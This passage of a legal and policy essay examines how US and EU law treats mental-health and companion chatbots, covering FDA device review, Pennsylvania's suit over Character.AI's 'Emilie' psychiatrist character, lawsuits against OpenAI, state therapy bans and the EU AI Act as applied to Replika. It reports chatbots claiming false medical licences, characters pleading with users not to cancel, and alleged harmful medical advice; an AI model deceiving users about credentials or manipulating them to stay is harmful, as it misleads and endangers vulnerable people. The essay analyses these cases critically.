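The FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Covington mentions contracts with the model developer and technical controls. A contract might require the developer to give notice of updates or keep an old version available, and a maker could also rerun its tests every night. The FDA can authorise a plan for future updates along with a device, called a predetermined change control plan, but this works badly for another company's updates because the maker may not know in advance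 what they will change.

The agency also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for developers of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. A developer would send the FDA confidential information about how its model works, where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions and when the developer will give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, and each maker would still have to prove its own device safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

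Model developers gain little by filing. The FDA acknowledges the "limited incentive to disclose", and the developers of the most popular models may have the least reason to help. Device makers could change that by choosing models partly based on whether a file exists, but very few such devices exist yet.

### The responses

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes for thinking about risk but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that sharp lines on the grid would lead companies to design products with the boundaries in mind rather than the danger. It also rejects broad claims of "competency", which imply that software has a clinician's general ability, and prefers tests of specific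 tasks.

That criticism is persuasive. A student who passes her exams has shown some general understanding, but a model can do well on an exam and then fail when the same case is worded differently. The objection applies less to the ten elements than to the doctor analogy, because most of the elements already describe specific tasks.

The Chamber also objects to treating tools as riskier simply because patients use them. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is indeed safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication, but that is because a clinician will see the questions first. Patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home usually have no clinician to check it.

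Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and other health care providers want device makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, told the 2025 committee that liability usually falls on those who deploy a tool, because technology companies have nothing like malpractice insurance. A rule that kept liability with deployers would weaken the maker's incentive to fix the model.

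AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, was apparently answering an earlier FDA request when it opposed new "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules and preferred to rely on existing quality rules (Healthcare Dive). Others question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors, and a federal agency that examines software as if it were a doctor comes close to doing the states' job.

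### What the category costs, and whom it misses

Of the categories examined so far, the medical device category would most thoroughly cover testing, monitoring and crisis response before anyone is hurt, but FDA review is slow and expensive. Company heads at the 2025 meeting complained of long reviews, high costs for small firms and uncertainty over whether insurers would pay, although none appears to have given figures. Insurers currently favour FDA-cleared prescription software and do not cover standalone conversational tools, so even a successful applicant may have trouble earning back the cost of its trials.

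A device maker's duties apply to a narrow use. The FDA's existing mental health devices each treat or assess a particular condition, such as insomnia, and a maker that wants to add another condition may need new evidence. This narrow scope helps a chatbot give calibrated answers, because its maker must know where it works. It is less helpful to patients who have both depression and anxiety, or who also want to talk about practical problems such as rent.

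The device category's greatest weakness is how little it covers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) emphasises that the FDA's August 2026 ideas apply only to functions that meet the definition of a device. The chair opened the 2025 meeting by setting aside "broadly available generative AI platforms", the products most people use. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, an advocacy group, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because young people with chronic illnesses rely on them for support. A psychologist from Slingshot AI argued that products like his company's app, Ash, can remain low-risk wellness tools under existing rules. A provider that can offer much the same conversation in a wellness product has little commercial reason to seek authorisation.

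Authorisation may also make it harder for injured patients to sue. Abrams warned that companies could use the FDA's decision as a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with full premarket approval. A patient harmed by a fully approved AI therapist might therefore have a weaker claim than one harmed by an unregulated companion app. Makers of devices cleared through a 510(k) generally get much less protection.

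### Dana and the prescription chatbot

The label on the committee's imaginary depression device would exclude Dana, even though she has diagnosed depression. She is 19, and the FDA counts patients aged 21 or under as paediatric for this purpose, although consumer law treats her as an adult. Her doctor could still prescribe the device off label, but nobody would have tested it on people her age.

If the FDA had authorised a version for young people, Dana's doctor would have examined her before she received it and agreed on what she should do if she got worse. The maker would have tested how the chatbot responds when a patient stops her medication, and whether people who, like Dana, have difficulty reading understand its answers. When she asked her question, the chatbot would be expected to find out whether she was in danger, explain the risk of withdrawal and put her in touch with someone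 who could help. Her doctor might also learn about the conversation, depending on the chatbot's design.

Even this device might not answer her fully. If its maker limited its scope to talking therapy, a question about antidepressants would fall outside it, and the tests could count a refusal as correct. A narrow scope makes a device easier to authorise, so makers have a reason to leave medication out.

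She might not ask the device anyway, because it would not read her letters or chat with her about her day. She has spent months confiding in a chatbot that does both. At night she would probably ask that chatbot instead, and its provider would have no duty to do any of this testing.

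## Character.AI's psychiatrist characters: the chatbot as unlicensed professional

American states forbid anyone without a medical licence to practise medicine or pose as a licensed doctor. These laws, which are much older than chatbots, apply whether or not a product is a medical device, and a state can often enforce them before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Pennsylvania used its law against Character Technologies, which had defended its chatbots as protected speech in *Garcia*. McDermott's *Character flaw*, a law firm's analysis, calls it the first enforcement action alleging that a chatbot practised medicine without a licence.

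### Emilie, "Doctor of psychiatry"

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he said he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, the character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication would help, and it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The character claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

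The complaint has a single count, under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to "purport" to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so, whether through a title or otherwise. The state doesn't have to prove injury. If it proves a violation, the court must order the offender to stop until properly licensed. Pennsylvania seeks that order and no money. The Shapiro Administration also announced it wanted a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continued.

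Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit but said its user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The company also pointed to disclaimers in every chat that tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice, as Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* reports.

This defence has some merit. An actor playing a surgeon can claim any qualification in the script without being prosecuted. According to the complaint, the investigator created his own character to talk to the others, so the company could argue that both sides were role-playing. But theatre audiences don't consult the actor about their own symptoms, as a chatbot's users can. When a user asks whether a character is licensed in his home state, the model often cannot distinguish a sincere question from role-play, and a false licence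 number is dangerous if the question is sincere. The company could train its characters to break from the role-play when asked this, which would spoil few stories.

McDermott concludes that disclaimers alone are not enough to protect a company. That is sensible advice to clients, but only a court can settle the question, and none appears to have done so.

Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, so the company might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. This defence is fairly strong for the description of Emilie as a psychiatrist but weak for the licence number, because the company's own model produced the number during the conversation.

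Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, while the case was apparently still undecided. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but not those that governments bring to enforce health and safety laws. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any buyer should remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The coalition had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before the bankruptcy filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

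Removing Emilie would not solve the problem on other platforms. In June, a Spotlight PA reporter tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked (White 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). On some sites the reporter had first written the description that made the character a doctor, so the test is better evidence of what these products will do on request than of what ordinary users encounter.

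### Posing as a doctor, and doing a doctor's work

Licensing laws apply to anyone who holds themselves out as a professional, or who does what only a professional may do, such as diagnosing an illness or prescribing a treatment, even if they admit to having no licence. Most of Pennsylvania's case is about holding out. Cooley (2026), another law firm, thinks that each of Emilie's claims could count as evidence of it, alone or combined with the others.

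A provider can test fairly easily whether its characters claim to be licensed by asking about their credentials in thousands of ways and counting the false answers. Practicing medicine without a license is much harder to define for a chatbot. A book may explain how doctors taper a drug, while deciding how a particular patient should taper it is a doctor's job. A chatbot that adapts every explanation to the person asking can move from general information to individual medical advice within a single reply.

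Several people are suing OpenAI in California over the second trigger. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. His suit claims this advice broke California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

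Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate), wrote him a recovery plan and persuaded him that seeing a doctor could be deadly. He then nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, which his physicians attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice (ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*). His lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician and ChatGPT Health halted until independent auditors find it safe (The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not designed to substitute for a health care provider.

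These claims are untested, and a missing licence may help the plaintiffs less than they hope. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no medical licence had treated a woman and allegedly left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that he had to meet the standard of those who practise lawfully, but that the missing licence did not prove he was careless. New York's legislature later changed that rule, but the reasoning is still useful. Nobody disputes that ChatGPT had no licence, but a court would still need to decide whether its advice was worse than a competent doctor's and whether it caused the harm.

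The theory has spread beyond medicine. Nippon, a company whose opponent in a lawsuit filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, OpenAI says the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", and its usage policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. That policy puts the responsibility on the user, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's health product, which invites people to connect their medical records.

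### Illinois, Nevada, Utah and California

In 2025 four states wrote chatbots into law directly, and they chose quite different things to forbid.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients | Up to $10,000 per violation |
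| Nevada, AB 406 | A provider may not suggest that its AI can give professional mental health care or is a therapist, and may not offer AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care from a human | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, HB 452 | A mental health chatbot is lawful, but its supplier must disclose that it is AI, may not sell users' health information, and may not target advertising using what they say | Up to $2,500 per violation |
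| California, AB 489 | AI may not use terms that indicate or imply that a licensed human is providing its health advice | Health licensing boards, with each use a separate violation |

Illinois bans chatbots from providing therapy, while California bans them only from giving the false impression that they are licensed. A chatbot in California may therefore discuss depression at length, provided it never implies that a clinician is answering. Nevada bans both, but its ban on therapy covers only systems built to provide it.

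AB 489 applies to a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so it covers the model's output, and a provider cannot comply just by correcting its website. A provider in California would probably break the law each time a character giving health advice invented surgical training, as some models did in Diep's experiment. But AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it is of little use to Rosenthal or Winters, who were both harmed in 2025.

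Utah's law is the most interesting for alignment because it gives a supplier a legal defence if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must provide for licensed therapists to help develop the chatbot, require testing before release and regularly afterwards, and set out how the chatbot responds when a user may come to harm. The tests must aim to show that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. The policy covers disclosure, testing, monitoring and crisis response, which the other three laws barely address. But it is optional, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk of ordinary therapy.

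More states have chosen bans than Utah's approach. By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### What a licensed human owes

A licence also imposes duties. A therapist must be competent, and a patient can sue her for falling below the standard of a reasonable colleague. She must keep confidences. She owes her patients loyalty, so she may not exploit their trust for money or sex. She also may not abandon a patient mid-treatment without notice and a chance to find someone else.

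A psychiatrist may sometimes have to break a patient's confidence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states adopted some version of the rule.

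The professional duties of competence and loyalty would transfer most easily to a chatbot provider. Competence would require testing and calibrated answers, and loyalty would rule out using a model to flatter users into staying or to sell them something when they are feeling low. Confidentiality would often need new law, because the main US health privacy rules bind health care providers and insurers but usually not a company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers. The rule against abandonment is close to the duty of continuity.

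The duty to warn is the hardest to transfer. A therapist knows perhaps a few dozen patients well, whereas a provider would have to use software to scan millions of conversations. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning violence and the software wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real threat, the provider would report about 100 innocent people for each dangerous one. Users who learned this would also confide less, including those who most needed to. Requiring trained people to review the most serious cases before anyone calls the police seems more workable, though strangers would still read some very private conversations.

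Unlicensed-practice law itself does not impose these duties on a chatbot. It requires the provider to stop the unlicensed practice, and a provider that removes the word "doctor" may owe its users no more than before.

### Licences for software and duties of loyalty

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in 2026 that clinical AI itself be required to hold a licence. Under Pennsylvania's Act, an offender must stop until licensed, but no licence exists for software. Such a licence could allow a system to do defined clinical work after an examination and under continuing supervision, much as the FDA's competency approach would for devices. A board could then discipline a system that performed badly, as well as prosecute one that presented itself as human.

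The comparison with doctors is weakest on discipline. When a board suspends a physician, her patients go to a colleague. If it suspended a model, every patient who used that model would lose it on the same day, so the board would be under great pressure not to act. The threat of suspension would also deter a company less than a doctor, who could lose her career, because the company could retire the model and submit its successor.

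In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people depend on them, give them sensitive information and cannot check what they do with it. He argued that these companies should therefore owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, even without a professional licence. He had companies like Google and Facebook in mind, but the argument fits chatbots better, since few people confided in a search engine the way Dana confides in her chatbot. It would also apply even if the chatbot had never claimed to be a therapist.

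Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that earns money from users' attention cannot serve both shareholders and users. Balkin replies that directors must obey the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first. This answers the legal objection but not the practical one. A provider paid by the hour of conversation would still look for the least loyal behaviour a court would tolerate, and "loyalty" is vague enough to permit a lot. A specific ban on appeals to guilt when users say goodbye would be easier to enforce.

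### Protection and lost access

Users lose almost nothing if chatbots are banned from claiming false credentials. A chatbot can give the same help without inventing a medical degree or a licence number like Emilie's, and people can judge the help better when they know where it comes from.

Bans on AI therapy itself are harder to justify. They protect people from products that may miss a suicidal crisis, and the FDA's advisers were also uneasy about AI therapy without a clinician. But not everyone who loses access to a therapy app will see a therapist instead. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others were waiting for legal clarity. General-purpose chatbots mostly remained available. Nevada's wording exempts systems not specifically programmed for care. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer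 therapy, an exemption that a provider of a general-purpose chatbot would surely cite. A ban may therefore push users towards general-purpose chatbots, as a strict device rule might.

No one knows how many people this harms, and the number depends on how good the banned apps were. Therabot's closely supervised trial suggests that a carefully built app can help. Given that uncertainty, Utah's approach looks better than a ban if the state makes its testing policy compulsory and checks the results. If it does neither, Illinois's ban is easier to justify, at least for severe illness.

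### Dana in four states

Dana's chatbot has never called itself a doctor, so AB 489 would not apply to its answer in California. In Nevada, her provider could say that it programmed the chatbot for any task, not specifically for mental health care. The outcome in Illinois is less certain because its law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health. Still, an evening chat with a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't count as offering therapy to the public.

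Utah's law might cover Dana. Coverage depends on whether a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, and whether the conversations resemble those with a therapist. Dana has spent months of evenings talking to the chatbot about her depression, so she could argue that it meets this test. Her provider would then have to tell her that she is talking to an AI, but she already knows this.

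The older rule against doing a doctor's work is more relevant to Dana's question. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to taper off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If Dana's chatbot wrote her a schedule for restarting or tapering her antidepressant, it would be doing something similar to what the parents allege. If it explained the general risks and sent her to a pharmacist, it would look much more like a well-informed friend. Licensing law permits this second reply but doesn't require it, and, like consumer law, it gives a cautious provider a reason to refuse the question.

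## Replika and the EU AI Act: a companion app under risk classes

Replika is a companion app in which each user designs a single character and talks to it as a friend, partner or mentor. Its maker, the American company Luka, sells companionship rather than treatment or professional advice, so device law and licensing law mostly don't apply. The European Union's AI Act does apply, because it covers AI systems of all kinds, including those that foreign companies sell in the EU. The Act sets duties according to risk and imposes few on Luka. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must not manipulate them in ways that cause serious harm. The Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use, so Luka does not have the testing and monitoring duties that come with that class.

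### The Act's classes and dates

The Act bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency from certain others. Companies that supply general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots run, have separate duties. One app may fall under several of these categories.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed the high-risk duties but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the transparency duties, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

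| Part of the Act | Trigger | Applies from | Replika's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and several other practices | February 2025; new bans on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, 2 December 2026 | In breach only if significant harm results or is likely |
| High-risk by listed use (Annex III) | The provider intends the system for a use on the list | 2 December 2027 | Outside, unless it reads emotions from voices or faces |
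| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | The system is a product that needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one | 2 August 2028 | Outside, unless Luka gives it a medical purpose |
| Transparency (Article 50) | The system talks to people or generates content, among other things | 2 August 2026 | Covered |
| General-purpose models | A company supplies a model capable of many different tasks | August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Depends on who supplies the model |

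A prohibited practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of Article 50, the limit is €15 million or 3%.

### When manipulation becomes illegal

Article 5 contains two bans that a companion app might breach. In the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, the ban on manipulation has four elements:

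1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique.

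The evidence about the techniques is fairly good. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) chose five apps from more than 130 companion apps, taking those with the most users among the ones that focus on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, signing up in the first, exploring the free features in the second, and subscribing and exploring the rest in the third. The script included leaving the app alone for 4 and 25 hours to see how it tried to get the user to return. Two people independently annotated recordings of the second and third rounds and then compared their notes.

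The researchers were looking partly for dark patterns, designs that skew users' choices or information to benefit the company at the users' expense. They counted 87 that hid or distorted information, 100 that skewed choices and 89 of other kinds. Replika had the most in the first two groups, 26 and 24, and accounted for five of the seven statements they marked as false.

Some designs rely on the user's relationship with the character. Replika places the character behind the subscription screen and has it express pleasure when the user buys it something. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Replika's character asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Nomi's character begged the user to stay and said it "would miss you deeply".

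Rauh and colleagues ask whether such designs count as manipulative techniques under Article 5. The subscription screen is the easier case because somebody at Luka chose to put the character there. A language model generated the plea, so Luka could say that nobody intended it. That defence would be weaker if Luka had trained the model to keep people talking, or had learned of the pleas and let them continue.

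The study is much less useful for the other elements. It describes a new user's experience over a short period, and the farewell messages were single replies. The counts also depend on how many screens an app has and on the judgement of the annotators, who disagreed on 12% of the patterns in the "other" group, for instance over whether a character's thanks for a purchase was manipulative. Above all, the researchers did not measure how any of this affected users.

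Significant harm will usually be the hardest element to prove. A month's unwanted subscription is probably too small a loss, while worsening depression or ruinous spending could be enough. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, which is relevant to companion apps because a single evening's use rarely does much damage. But lonely people are more likely to choose a companion app, so a regulator could not prove that the app causes loneliness just by surveying its users.

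The ban on exploiting vulnerability may be easier to apply to a child or to someone whose depression amounts to a disability. Loneliness alone probably doesn't qualify, since almost anyone may experience it. Luka asks about mental health in Replika's sign-up survey, which could count against the company because it can then hardly claim it didn't know some users were vulnerable.

### Telling users that Replika is an AI

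Article 50 requires a provider to design its system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. A provider cannot rely on it if the public, including children and other vulnerable people, can use the system and might find it less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. Luka might argue that nobody could mistake an app advertised as an AI friend for a person, but the Commission lists AI companions among its examples of systems that Article 50 covers. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game can be exempt.

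For most chatbots, one prominent notice before the first conversation is enough. A line in the terms of use does not count as sufficient notice. The Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" where users may become emotionally attached or dependent, or are in distress. The provider must also make sure the system discloses what it is whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

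This last requirement affects the model's behaviour most directly. A provider can display a banner without changing the model, but it must test a character to find out how it answers a sincere question about its nature.

Reminders may achieve less. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see too often. The notice also discloses only that the conversation is artificial, while the rest of the app can suggest that the character has an inner life. Replika displays a "diary" of what the character did and thought while the user was away, and Rauh and colleagues recorded 23 instances in which the app implied that the character had feelings or other internal states. If the diary misleads people into paying, consumer law is a more promising basis for a complaint than Article 50.

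The guidelines appear to be final. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved only their content. It planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready, and they would apply only from then, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered translations. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 50 itself has applied since August.

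### Why Replika is not high-risk

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In most of them, an institution uses AI to decide something about a person, such as whether she gets a job or a loan. The list is exhaustive, and companionship is not in any of the eight areas.

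The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Act does not specifically class language-based companions as high-risk. They add that a companion may be high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from biometric data, for example during voice or video calls.

The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. A model that recognises despair in a user's typed words is not using biometric data, but it would be if it inferred despair from the tremor in her voice. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate and suggests how to feel better, even if it shows the results to nobody else. A voice version of Replika that responded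 to a user's tone might fall into the same class, depending on what Luka intended it to do.

The Commission has good reasons for caution, since emotion recognition systems are unreliable and people express emotions differently across cultures. Still, the rule creates an odd incentive, because a provider that trained its companion to detect when a caller was crying would take on far more duties than one that did not. Detecting a crisis from the user's words would not add these duties.

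The high-risk duties are much closer to what users of a companion app need. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must also consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and update its analysis with what it learns after release. For Replika, this could mean setting a limit in advance on how many suicidal messages the character may fail to recognise, then testing whether it stays within that limit.

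These guidelines are less settled than the ones on transparency. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### The model behind the app

The duties on general-purpose models fall on whoever supplies the model. If Luka builds on another company's model, that company must document it and give Luka the information needed to use it properly. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, together with the ability to generate language, images or audio.

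Suppliers of the most capable models have further duties because their models may pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Rauh and colleagues suggest that the models in companion apps might qualify because of the harm they can do. This seems doubtful because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model can be very good at making someone feel needed without meeting that test. The same researchers thought the text and image models in these apps were far from the state of the art.

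### Italy's fine against Replika

In February 2023, before the AI Act was final, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined the company €5 million after finding that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had informed them poorly and had no effective way to keep children out.

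Rauh and colleagues found similar faults in other companion apps. Linky and Nomi, for example, reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", although EU law requires companies to specify their purposes. Enforcing data protection law is valuable because companion apps collect unusually intimate information, and an order to stop processing data can effectively close a chatbot. But it gives regulators much less control over how the character behaves. An app with a lawful privacy notice and a reliable age check could still send adults messages pleading with them not to leave.

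In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users reacted with distress, and they learned how much control the company had over their relationships with their chatbots. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not cover abrupt changes to a character, so the Act offers Replika's users very little protection against them.

### The dispute over adding companions to the list

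Rauh and colleagues want the EU to class any AI service with "significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk. Providers would have to assess the service's safety before release, arrange human oversight, and report incidents after release. They argue that the documented harm and the vulnerability of many users justify this classification.

One proposal is to update Annex III under the criteria in Article 7. Several criteria fit companion apps well, including harm that a type of system has already caused, its users' vulnerability and the imbalance of power between them and the company. But Article 7 lets the Commission add a use only within one of the eight existing areas. Companionship is in none of them, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments would probably have to amend the Act itself, soon after an amendment meant to lighten companies' burdens.

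The main argument against listing is that people form relationships with general-purpose chatbots too, so a test based on "potential" could make nearly every popular chatbot high-risk. The Commission argues that keeping the list short avoids unnecessary burdens for most systems. There were 337 active companion apps in July 2025, and a small developer might find the paperwork harder to manage than Luka would.

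Some of the duties also suit companion apps poorly. Human oversight makes sense when an official can overrule a computer's recommendation about a benefit claim. In a private conversation, the overseer would be a stranger reading what the user confides. Listing companion apps in Annex III would not necessarily bring in an outside examiner either, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Critics can add that existing consumer and data protection law already covers many of the faults described in the study, as Rauh and colleagues acknowledge. The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could ban particular manipulative designs directly.

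The objection about breadth is strong against the researchers' wording but weaker against a narrower entry for apps that companies sell mainly as friends or partners. Luka could hardly claim it didn't know that Replika fit that description. Consumer law can penalize a misleading subscription screen, but it would not require Luka to test how the character handles a crisis before releasing it. That duty seems justified even if the company does its own assessment, because regulators could demand the results after an incident. The narrower entry would not cover people who use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion.

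### Dana under the AI Act

Dana is one of those people. If she lived in the EU, her provider would have to tell her that she is talking to an AI. The Commission would probably also expect the provider to remind her, because she confides in the chatbot when she is distressed and asks it about her health. But she would not learn from a reminder whether she can safely stop taking an antidepressant.

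A wrong answer to that question would probably not breach Article 5. Her depression might count as a disability, but making a mistake is different from exploiting that disability. The case for a breach would be stronger if the provider had trained the model to prolong conversations and the model had therefore talked her out of ringing a pharmacist.

Dana's chatbot could still be high-risk because of uses other than hers. Under the draft guidelines, as Mayer Brown summarises them, a provider is treated as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude them. The chatbot could therefore enter the class because it might be used to rank job applicants, but not because Dana depends on it every evening. The provider can avoid this by clearly ruling out the listed uses in its instructions and advertising. Dana's use is not on the list, so her conversations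 would not have to change.

The duties on general-purpose models may help Dana more. The provider of her all-purpose assistant probably supplies one of the most capable models, so it would have to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. Goodwin reports that the Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office direct supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. But a systemic risk must be large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. One bad answer about medication does not meet that standard, although a fault that gave the same answer to millions of people might. Luka could escape these duties if its model is weak enough, even though it sells intimacy.

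## A chatbot for stroke patients: how design choices change the legal class

Replika would face the AI Act's high-risk duties if its maker gave it a medical purpose and medical device law then required an outside review. A provider can give a chatbot a medical purpose almost by accident, through small decisions such as whether it comments on a patient's own symptoms. In November 2026, Marsfeldt and colleagues worked through ten such decisions for a chatbot that helps people recover from a stroke.

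More than half of stroke survivors have lasting physical or cognitive effects, and hospitals often send them home quickly. The chatbot in the study would answer patients' health questions at home, collect questionnaires about their recovery, and encourage them to keep up their treatment.

### How the study reached its answers

Two design researchers who had already worked on a stroke chatbot in the Czech Republic listed the decisions that designers of health chatbots must make and the options for each. They judged how each option would affect the chatbot's position under EU law. Four legal scholars reviewed those judgements separately and sent written comments. The group reached agreement after three rounds, and in the last round a stroke doctor checked that the results made clinical sense.

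No regulator or notified body ruled on any option, so the classes below are predictions. The lawyers rarely disagreed, but they appear to be co-authors from a single Czech university, and an authority elsewhere might read the rules differently. At least one prediction looks doubtful. The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps courts and similar bodies apply the law, but Marsfeldt and colleagues think a chatbot that tells a patient when he may legally drive again would probably be high-risk too, because it gives legal advice.

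### The device classes and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products, including software, that their makers intend for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Rule 11 of the regulation classifies most medical software by the harm an error could cause.

| Class | Software it covers | Example | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Software with no medical purpose | A general-purpose chatbot | None under device law |
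| I | Medical software that no higher class covers | A fertility calculator | The maker certifies it and keeps technical documentation |
| IIa | Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | A list of cancer treatments suited to a patient's history | A notified body reviews the documentation, including clinical evidence and quality management |
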